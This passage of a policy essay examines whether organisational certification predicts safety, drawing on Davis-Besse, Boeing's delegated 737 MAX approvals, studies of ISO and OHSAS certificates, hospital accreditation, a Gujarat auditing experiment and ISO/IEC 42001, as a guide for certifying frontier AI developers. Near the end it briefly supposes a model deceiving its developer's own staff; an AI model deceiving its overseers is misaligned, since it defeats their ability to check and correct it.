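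The NRC records that its staff reviewed 20 outside assessments of Davis-Besse and were satisfied by 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected its organisational problems. A partial test came in 2010, when the company examined the replacement lid during a planned shutdown and found new cracks in its nozzles before they had caused serious corrosion. The early detection was partly due to NRC rules that had required much more thorough examinations of reactor lids since 2003.

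There were reforms across the industry too. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004 INPO, the American industry's peer-review body, published principles for a strong safety culture. From 2006 the NRC had inspectors record the cultural causes of faults more systematically, and it could ask a plant with serious problems to commission an independent assessment of its culture. In 2011 it issued a policy statement setting out what it expected of everyone it regulates.

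GAO recommended a method for spotting an operator's decline before equipment failed, but the NRC refused, saying this would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that analysing changes in a company's performance did not mean telling it how to run itself. Certifiers of AI developers will face the same dispute, because it is hard to judge whether a company gives enough weight to safety without judging its managers' decisions.

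Regulators hesitate to use their power to close a plant. By 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At Davis-Besse, the high cost of a shutdown seems to have led the agency to demand stronger proof before ordering one. An AI regulator whose only sanction was to suspend a developer's whole business might hesitate even longer, especially if hospitals and government departments depended on the developer's models.

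### Failures and the long-run record

Investigators wrote these reports because something had gone wrong, so the reports cannot show how often safety practice decays at licensed companies. When GAO wrote about Davis-Besse, 104 reactors at 65 American sites held operating licences. Most have never had an inquiry of this kind, but nobody knows how many had similar safety gaps that closed unnoticed or remain hidden.

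Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. GAO notes that a plant typically produces several hundred reports a month about problems and repairs, and the clogged filters at Davis-Besse were among thousands of such items. Finding out whether clogged filters predict a damaged reactor would also require a count of the plants that had clogged filters but undamaged lids, which case reports never include.

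The long-run American record is good. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, over more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). King's figures show that accident precursors, which are smaller warning events, have also become rarer. Japan's record is much worse. The country had accumulated about 1,500 reactor-years when three reactors melted down at Fukushima, although the three meltdowns shared a cause and should count as one accident.

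With 95% confidence, 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown show only that the average rate is below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. The normal risk estimated for Davis-Besse was less than a tenth of that, so the record cannot confirm such estimates. It also cannot separate the effect of licensing from the effects of good engineering and luck, because no country has a comparable group of unlicensed power reactors. FirstEnergy came close to disaster, and JCO and TEPCO reached it, all while holding valid licences. The absence of meltdowns over those 4,000 reactor-years does not rule out that other operators came close without anyone noticing.

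## Case reports: Boeing and the limits of delegated approval

Boeing is the hardest test of organisational approval in aviation. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has acted for the FAA under delegation. Some of them saw the danger and did not tell the FAA, whereas inspectors at the nuclear plants mostly missed or misjudged what the operator was doing.

### MCAS and the staff who reviewed it

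The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave false readings, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

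This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, uses about 600,000 pages of records to trace the delegated employees' part in approving MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegated employees knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

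In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated employee agreed to the plan. In 2015, another delegated employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, which were later central to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

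So the delegated staff had enough expertise to identify the danger, but they failed to get the information to the regulator, perhaps partly because of pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey of delegated staff, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a finding, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing had these results while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft, and the committee got them from a whistleblower.

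The FAA also lacked information that Boeing's managers had. In March 2016, those managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

The committee also found failures that delegation does not explain. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on the 787, and FAA offices had communicated poorly with each other. More direct government review would not have solved either problem by itself.

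Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee acknowledged that delegated employees broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent, but it concluded that the system itself was flawed. An auditor who checked only for compliance might have approved much of the process that produced MCAS.

### The law of 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law gives the FAA a say over new members of the delegated units and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law forbids supervisors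 at airliner manufacturers to interfere with delegated staff.

These provisions address the failures over MCAS fairly directly, but they are hard to enforce. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA oversight offices were understaffed and that delegated staff were still at risk of undue pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

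### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit that the airline doesn't need. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that workers had removed the door plug for a repair during assembly and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing reserved this job for particular technicians, but according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of them was working when colleagues closed the plug. Boeing's procedures contained the right safeguards, but the quality inspection depended on a record of the job, and nobody had made one, so the inspection never took place.

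The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and found the FAA's inspections and audits ineffective (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The FAA had not effectively dealt with known problems in Boeing's record-keeping and handling of parts, despite repeated signs of concern (Airport Industry-News). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA (CBS News).

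The FAA had taken over final approval of each new MAX from Boeing's delegated staff in 2019, so the FAA itself had cleared this aircraft to fly. By then the cabin wall covered the plug, so a government inspector at the end of production could not make up for an inspection missed earlier.

After the blowout, the FAA spent six weeks auditing MAX production. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, failed seven of 13. At Spirit, the auditors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal.

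Each check covered one part of production, and many of the failures involved workers who did not follow an approved procedure, so these figures don't mean that 37% of Boeing's aircraft were unsafe. But a production certificate is supposed to assure that workers follow approved procedures, and Boeing's was valid throughout. The FAA found dozens of failures in six weeks once it looked harder, which suggests that its routine surveillance had been too light.

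### What managers and workers told the expert panel

The 2020 law also required an outside review of safety culture at companies with delegated authority to design and build airliners. The review panel began work in March 2023, ten months before the blowout. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. It reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

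The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Managers described a "safety journey" of new policies, training and committees. Many employees did not know the purpose of these programmes, and employees of all kinds doubted that the programmes would last. Boeing encouraged staff to report problems through a portal, Speak Up, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone tracked those informal reports. Managers who controlled pay and promotion might also have to investigate reports about their own part of the company.

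In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system as meeting the intent of international and American standards. In 2024 the panel agreed that the written procedures reflected those standards, but found that Boeing had not fully put them into practice. The company counted how many people completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. When the main manual was revised, the only explanation of the changes was the note "Major Rewrite". These findings bear directly on organisational certificates, because an auditor who relied on Boeing's documents would have seen a much better safety system than the one its employees described.

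The same gap appeared in the delegated unit. Boeing had moved the unit's engineers under new supervisors to protect their independence, and the panel thought this was an improvement. But some engineers had little contact with the new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing could still retaliate against them through pay and the rankings that decide whom it furloughs first. The panel asked Boeing for measures of whether the reforms were working and received none.

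The panel's evidence has limits. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and had no similar company for comparison, so the gap between managers and workers might be common in large firms. One member managed the FAA office that certifies Boeing. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which probably made those employees more guarded. A certifier of AI developers could still copy the panel's method by asking people at every level how the company handles a safety concern and comparing their answers with the written policy. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

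### Powers withdrawn and returned

The FAA never revoked Boeing's authorisation to run the delegated unit. It restricted particular aircraft and powers instead, and later relaxed those restrictions.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Grounds the 737 MAX, which returns to service from November 2020 |
| 2019 | Takes over the final approval of each new MAX |
| 2022 | Takes over the final approval of each new 787, because of production faults |
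| January 2024 | Limits MAX production to 38 aircraft a month |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing approve finished MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raises the production limit to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Supports an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing approve all finished MAX and 787 aircraft again |

The alternating weeks gave the FAA an unusually direct test of a delegated firm. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that production quality findings were comparable over eight months, whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. This is better evidence than a review of Boeing's manuals, because both sides were checking the output of the same factories. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and similar findings could also mean that both sides were overlooking the same faults,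 such as missing bolts behind a cabin wall, which either side would have been unlikely to spot.

The FAA seems to recognise this weakness. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Earlier inspection would address the cause of the blowout better than inspecting the finished aircraft again, provided that the FAA does move the inspectors.

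Boeing's delegated authority is now largely back in place. In 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation for three years. In October 2026 it certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). By November it had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver 737s from there or speed up production. It is aiming for 52 MAX aircraft a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). That target could bring back the schedule pressure that investigators described.

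### A holder too important to lose its approval

The FAA does revoke certificates, as it did in October 2019 with Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair firm that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. It found that Xtra had not kept the required records or shown that it had suitable equipment and trained staff. After the revocation, airlines could take their repairs to other firms.

Boeing would be hard to replace. It is the only American manufacturer of large airliners, and its main rival, Airbus, has years of orders waiting. If the FAA revoked Boeing's delegated authority, it would have to find people to do the work of more than 1,000 Boeing employees or let certification become much slower. Airlines, suppliers and factory workers would suffer along with the managers responsible. A threat to revoke the authority is therefore hard to believe, and Boeing's managers presumably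 know this.

The FAA may have held back because it judged that Boeing could improve faster if it kept its approval, not because it felt unable to act. But there are signs that it was reluctant to act. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and after the second crash it grounded the MAX only once China, the EU and Canada had done so.

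Partial sanctions were more credible. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. A production limit of 47 aircraft a month would allow Boeing to build 108 more a year than a limit of 38, so the limit gave the company a strong reason to satisfy the FAA. Both measures left the rest of the company running, and the FAA could lift them in stages as it gained confidence.

Frontier AI has the same problem in a milder form. Only a handful of companies are leading developers, and a government that considers AI vital to its economy or defence would hesitate to close one. But many customers can switch to another company's model much faster than an airline can replace its fleet, though rivals might lack the computing power to serve everyone at once. A regulator could also stop a developer from releasing its next model, or from using it internally, without shutting down the models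 that hospitals and businesses already rely on.

The FAA certifies aircraft as well as companies, so it could ground the 737 MAX without withdrawing Boeing's own certification. An AI regulator with no power over individual models would have to choose between leaving an unsafe model in use and suspending its developer's certification.

### The accident record and the cost of ending delegation

Boeing's failures happened in a very safe industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 7.9 million in the previous decade. The later period includes both MAX crashes. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

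Delegation has been part of the American system since the 1920s, so it is compatible with a high level of safety. But the safety record isn't evidence that delegation causes that safety, because pilot training, air traffic control, duplicate systems and open accident investigations all contribute, and the present form of company-wide delegation dates only from 2005. The industry-wide average also hides the risk of a particular design. Two new MAX aircraft crashed within five months while the industry as a whole was becoming safer.

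Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator could do the work alone. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA was defending its own system, but the staffing problem is real. The expert panel found that both Boeing's delegated unit and the FAA office overseeing it were struggling to keep experienced staff.

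The estimate supports delegating much of the work, but not all of it. Reviewing MCAS required a few well-informed government engineers to examine one new system and its reliance on one sensor. An AI regulator could likewise leave routine tests to a developer's staff and examine the most dangerous capabilities itself. The regulator would still depend on the developer to disclose which parts of a model were new, and Boeing's employees had a commercial reason to present MCAS as nothing new.

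## Statistical studies: do certified organisations perform better?

Researchers compare large numbers of certified and uncertified organisations to learn whether the certified ones are usually safer, despite failures like Boeing's. There are too few frontier AI developers to do this well for AI, so the evidence comes from factories, chemical plants, hospitals and power stations. Much of it concerns management-system certificates, the kind that several AI developers already hold.

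### Why certified firms may be safer anyway

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can mislead, because firms usually choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 careful factories have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and 100 careless ones have 8. Sixty of the careful factories and 20 of the careless ones get a certificate, which changes nothing about how they work. The certified factories then average 5 injuries and the uncertified ones 6.7. The certified group's rate is 25% lower only because careful factories were more likely to get certified, which economists call a selection effect.

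A buyer could still use this certificate to find a safer supplier, because it matters little to the buyer why certified factories are safer. But a government would gain nothing by making it compulsory. All 200 factories would hold it, workers would get hurt as often as before, and buyers could no longer use it to identify the safer factories.

Organisations that perform badly may also be more likely to seek certification. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, suggest that heavy polluters may seek an environmental certificate to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections. If so, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would make a useful certificate look worthless.

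Researchers have several ways of dealing with selection, none of them perfect.

| Method | What researchers compare | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Certified firms with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and past record | Differences that nobody recorded, such as how much managers care about safety |
| Before and after | The same organisations before and after certification | Anything else that changed over the same years |
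| Difference-in-differences | The change at certified firms with the change at uncertified ones | Other improvements that managers began at the same time |
| Instrumental variables | Firms that some outside circumstance made more or less likely to get certified | The circumstance may affect safety in other ways |
| Random assignment | Groups formed by lottery | Little within a large experiment, but the result may not hold elsewhere |

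### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was for many years the main international standard for managing health and safety at work, and its successor, ISO 45001, is based on it. OHSAS 18001 requires a firm to have certain processes and procedures, but sets no limit on injuries. The strongest evidence in its favour comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combines records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with government injury data for individual American workplaces.

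Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so selection accounts for part of their better record. Viswanathan and colleagues combine matching with difference-in-differences and estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. Cases in which a worker had to change jobs or go on restricted duties fell by 24%. The main doubt is about timing, because a manager who has just decided to take safety seriously may hire a safety officer, replace old machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effects of the other changes.

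A certificate for something other than safety seems to do less for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters were also much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster and paid more. Quality management may have caused some of that growth, but ambitious, well-run companies were probably more likely to adopt the standard, and matching cannot fully correct for this.

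The same doubt applies to *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), which examined 211 certified American manufacturers. Safety improved after certification, and it improved more at firms whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spread to others. This would be encouraging for AI developers, whose systems fit that description. But sales, productivity and profits also rose, so these firms may have been doing well for reasons unrelated to a safety certificate.

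Spanish data are less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used interviews with managers at 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. The certified companies had about 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others about 62. Some of this difference remained after the researchers allowed for industry and size. But their full statistical model explained less than 5% of the variation between companies, and nearly all of that came from the companies' industry.

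Across 51 industries, those with higher rates of minor accidents also tended to have a larger share of certified companies (a correlation of about 0.6). This is consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certificates. Builders may feel more pressure than schools to get certified, and among builders, the more careful ones may be more likely to do it.

In the Spanish survey, certified companies averaged 0.59 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, against 0.05 at the others. A few deaths at very small firms could account for the higher figure, because both figures are averages of individual companies' rates. One death at a firm with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000, so six such deaths among the 1,898 certified companies would be enough to produce the 0.59. The survey also covered only one point in time, and some companies may have sought certification because of an earlier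 accident. For both reasons, the difference doesn't show that certification is dangerous.

### Pollution, and certificates that exist on paper

ISO 14001 is the equivalent standard for environmental management. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared over 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for other factors. In a companion paper on about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations. The "weak sword" of the title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, so these results suggest that certification can help even when enforcement is fairly weak.

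Nemati and colleagues list four other studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out that some of the early favourable studies were poor. Those studies relied on questionnaires, and the people judging the effect of certification were probably those who had chosen it.

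The studies may disagree partly because the effects of certification really do vary. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the standard's effect on pollution differs between countries and types of environmental impact. They also warn that the usual instrumental-variable corrections for selection may not be sufficient, which is a reason for caution about both favourable and unfavourable results.

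Certified facilities also differ greatly in how well they implement the standard. Researchers who accounted for this found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between facilities certified to ISO 14001 and uncertified ones. Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified facilities, but those that implemented it poorly did not.

Poor implementers practise what researchers call symbolic compliance. They write the documents and pass the audit, but their staff work much as before. Firms have a motive to do this because a certificate improves their image even if their practice doesn't change. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that symbolic compliance also explains the weak results in Spain. Boeing's safety management system had a similar gap between what its manuals described and what happened in its factories.

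Symbolic compliance differs from drift because the firm never worked the way its auditors approved. The firm would keep passing audits of the same kind even if they were more frequent, because its paperwork is always in order.

### Compulsory certification in the chemical industry

Most of these studies concern firms that volunteered. The American chemical industry provides a rare test of what happens when certification becomes a requirement.

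The chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, had badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt its codes on safety and the environment, but at first they assessed themselves. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) reports that a campaign group called 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and of those only 17% answered all nine. The association introduced peer review in 1996. When the group repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

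Between 1988 and 2001, joining the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants. Membership may have protected companies from criticism without requiring much of them.

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent, accredited auditing firm, which inspected headquarters and plants. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The requirement reduces the selection problem, because most companies had joined the association for reasons other than the certificate. Companies still chose whether to join the programme, and researchers tried to correct for this with instrumental variables.

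Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities, inside and outside the programme, from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. The 2014 version of the study also found no such effect on fatal accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the final version of their paper, followed 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

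Certification may still have brought a small improvement, which noisy data can easily hide. But these results are disappointing for a scheme with independent auditors, site visits and regular renewal, which is roughly what many people have in mind for AI.

Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little pressure because chemical companies already had strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so companies outside it had to do many of the same things. As of 2000, the association had never expelled a member for breaking its rules.

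Motivation may also matter. Firms that volunteer for OHSAS 18001 often want to improve and can use the standard as a method, while firms that need a certificate to keep their membership may simply want to pass. If that explains the difference, the 20% reduction in injuries at volunteers is a poor guide to what a compulsory certificate would achieve at an unwilling AI developer.

Unlike the chemical companies, AI developers are still subject to few laws on how they work, so a certificate could change their practice more.

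### Hospitals

For hospitals, the organisational certificate is called accreditation. Patients' survival gives researchers an outcome that matters and that hospitals record carefully.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and no study concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. This is a good record, although journals tend to favour positive findings and a count of studies does not show how large the benefits are. The comparisons that found lower mortality also came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish.

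Several of the studies found that patients were less likely to die in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that complied less. As with ISO 14001, the degree of compliance seems to be more informative than the certificate, and that information is lost if the auditor records only a pass.

The South Korean study *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, and reports that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days of admission afterwards. Staffing levels and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. But treatments may have improved at every hospital over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that improvement from the effect of accreditation. According to *Comparison of Major Clinical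 Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, studies that compare accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones somewhat favour accreditation for short-term mortality, but show no clear effect on measures such as length of stay.

American hospitals can choose between accreditors, much as companies choose between certification bodies. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in February 2026, compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference. The choice of accreditor therefore made little measurable difference, but the comparison cannot show whether either accreditor improves care.

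### Safety culture scores at American nuclear plants

If certifiers are to assess an AI developer's safety culture, it would help to know whether measured culture is related to safety. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used unusually good data from a survey of 2,876 people at 63 sites, which covered 97% of American nuclear plants. Two of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for INPO, the industry's peer-review body.

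They averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance from the same year and the following one. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, human errors, injuries, inspectors' findings and safety complaints to the NRC. Sites with better scores had better records on several of these measures.

The relationships between culture scores and performance were probably modest. From earlier research, Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, which would mean that culture scores account for 4 to 9% of the variation in performance. Such estimates are also imprecise with only 63 sites, where a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.47. At a correlation of that size, a certifier who compared two plants by their scores would identify the safer one only slightly more than half the time.

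It is also hard to tell whether the scores predict performance or only reflect how the plant is already doing. A correlation with the next year's record doesn't settle this, because a plant that struggles one year will often struggle the next, and its staff know that it is struggling. The bad record may even cause the bad score, if workers lose faith in their managers after several emergency shutdowns and rate them lower. A survey is useful as a warning only if it provides information that the plant's existing record does not.

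Earlier studies that followed organisations over time gave mixed results. In a five-year study, a group's attitudes to safety predicted its members' behaviour, and that behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but the attitudes themselves did not predict accidents. Another study, at a single manufacturer, found that attitudes did predict minor injuries over the next five months. A study of offshore oil and gas installations compared only 13 of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

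Reviews that pool many studies find correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 between better safety culture scores and fewer accidents or injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour are higher, at 0.43 to 0.61. But employees reported that behaviour themselves, and those who rate their company's safety culture highly are likely to rate their own habits highly too.

The nuclear workers' answers also did not determine whether their plant could operate. If an AI developer's certificate depended on a staff survey, managers would have a reason to coach staff, and staff would have a reason to protect their employer in their answers.

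### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A certificate might fail to identify safe firms because the standard is poor or because the auditor does not report what it finds. A randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat isolated the second problem, because the limits were clear and researchers could check the auditors' readings.

Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

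But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants this was less than the cost of taking and analysing the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

The researchers worked with the regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants they changed the system in four ways:

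- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system had led auditors who were capable of honest work to report falsely.

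Under the old system, a pass was weak evidence that a plant met the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Out of 100 plants, auditors therefore reported at most 7 of the 59 offenders and passed at least 52 of them, or 88%. The lenient auditor in the earlier invented example passed only 60% of inadequate developers. Even if the auditors never wrongly reported a compliant plant, only 41 of the 93 plants they passed were within the limit, or 44%, compared with 41% of all plants in the region.

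Better audits also reduced pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Without those penalties, accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Proposals to have someone other than the AI developer choose and pay its auditor would therefore copy only part of the package that succeeded in Gujarat.

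The auditors were also measuring something simple, which an engineer can check by returning to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and repeating the reading. Nobody can check an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture this way, although a second team could check whether a developer ran the tests it reported or restricted access to its model weights.

### Common accidents and rare disasters

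At best, certification reduces injuries by about a fifth. That is worth having across thousands of workplaces, but a certificate is weak evidence of how safe any one of them is. If an uncertified workplace averages five injuries a year and a certified one averages four, the uncertified one will still, by chance, have fewer injuries in about three years out of ten. The benefit shrinks or disappears when firms comply only on paper, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that it may also disappear when certification is mandatory.

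Frontier AI regulators worry most about disasters that may never have happened before, and studies of this kind could not detect certification's effect on them. Suppose an uncertified developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and certification halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 50 catastrophes at uncertified developers and 25 at certified ones. With five developers in each group, this would take about 10,000 years.

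Researchers get around this by counting smaller events, as Morrow and colleagues did with shutdowns and errors. This works when small failures and disasters have the same causes, as when a habit of ignoring procedures leads to both. But Davis-Besse had the NRC's best ratings while acid was eating through its reactor lid, and a factory can prevent many cuts and falls with gloves and handrails without making an explosion any less likely. Similarly, a certified AI developer might have fewer outages and leak less customer data, yet be no better than its rivals at noticing that a model is deceiving the developer's own staff.

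## Certificates on record: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP at frontier developers

The certificates in those studies concerned injuries, pollution and patient care. Frontier developers hold similar credentials for AI and information security. The main ones are ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system certificate for AI; SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects its systems and customer data; and FedRAMP, a US government security authorisation for cloud services.

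### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, a 51-page standard published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. A shop with a customer-service chatbot and a company that trains frontier models can both be certified under it.

Under ISO's *Information technology* (2023), a company first decides the scope of its management system, which may cover only part of the business. The standard then treats that part as the "organization" and the people who run it as "top management". An auditor could therefore certify one division without examining any decision by the company's chief executive.

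The company next writes criteria for which AI risks are acceptable. It assesses each risk against them, considering how likely the risk is and how it could affect the company, individuals and society. Then it chooses controls, which are measures that limit the risk, and must compare them with the reference controls listed in an annex. It can leave out a listed control if it explains why in a document called the statement of applicability. One acceptable reason is that the company's own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Finally, designated managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

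ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Its controls on the life cycle of an AI system cover design, testing, deployment, monitoring and record-keeping, but they "leave many details undefined", according to lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*. The standard also has to suit organisations such as shops, so it can hardly be more specific. But this means that a developer that refuses to release any model that would help a novice make a pathogen, and one that accepts moderate help because biologists want the product, could both conform, provided each wrote down its criteria and followed them.

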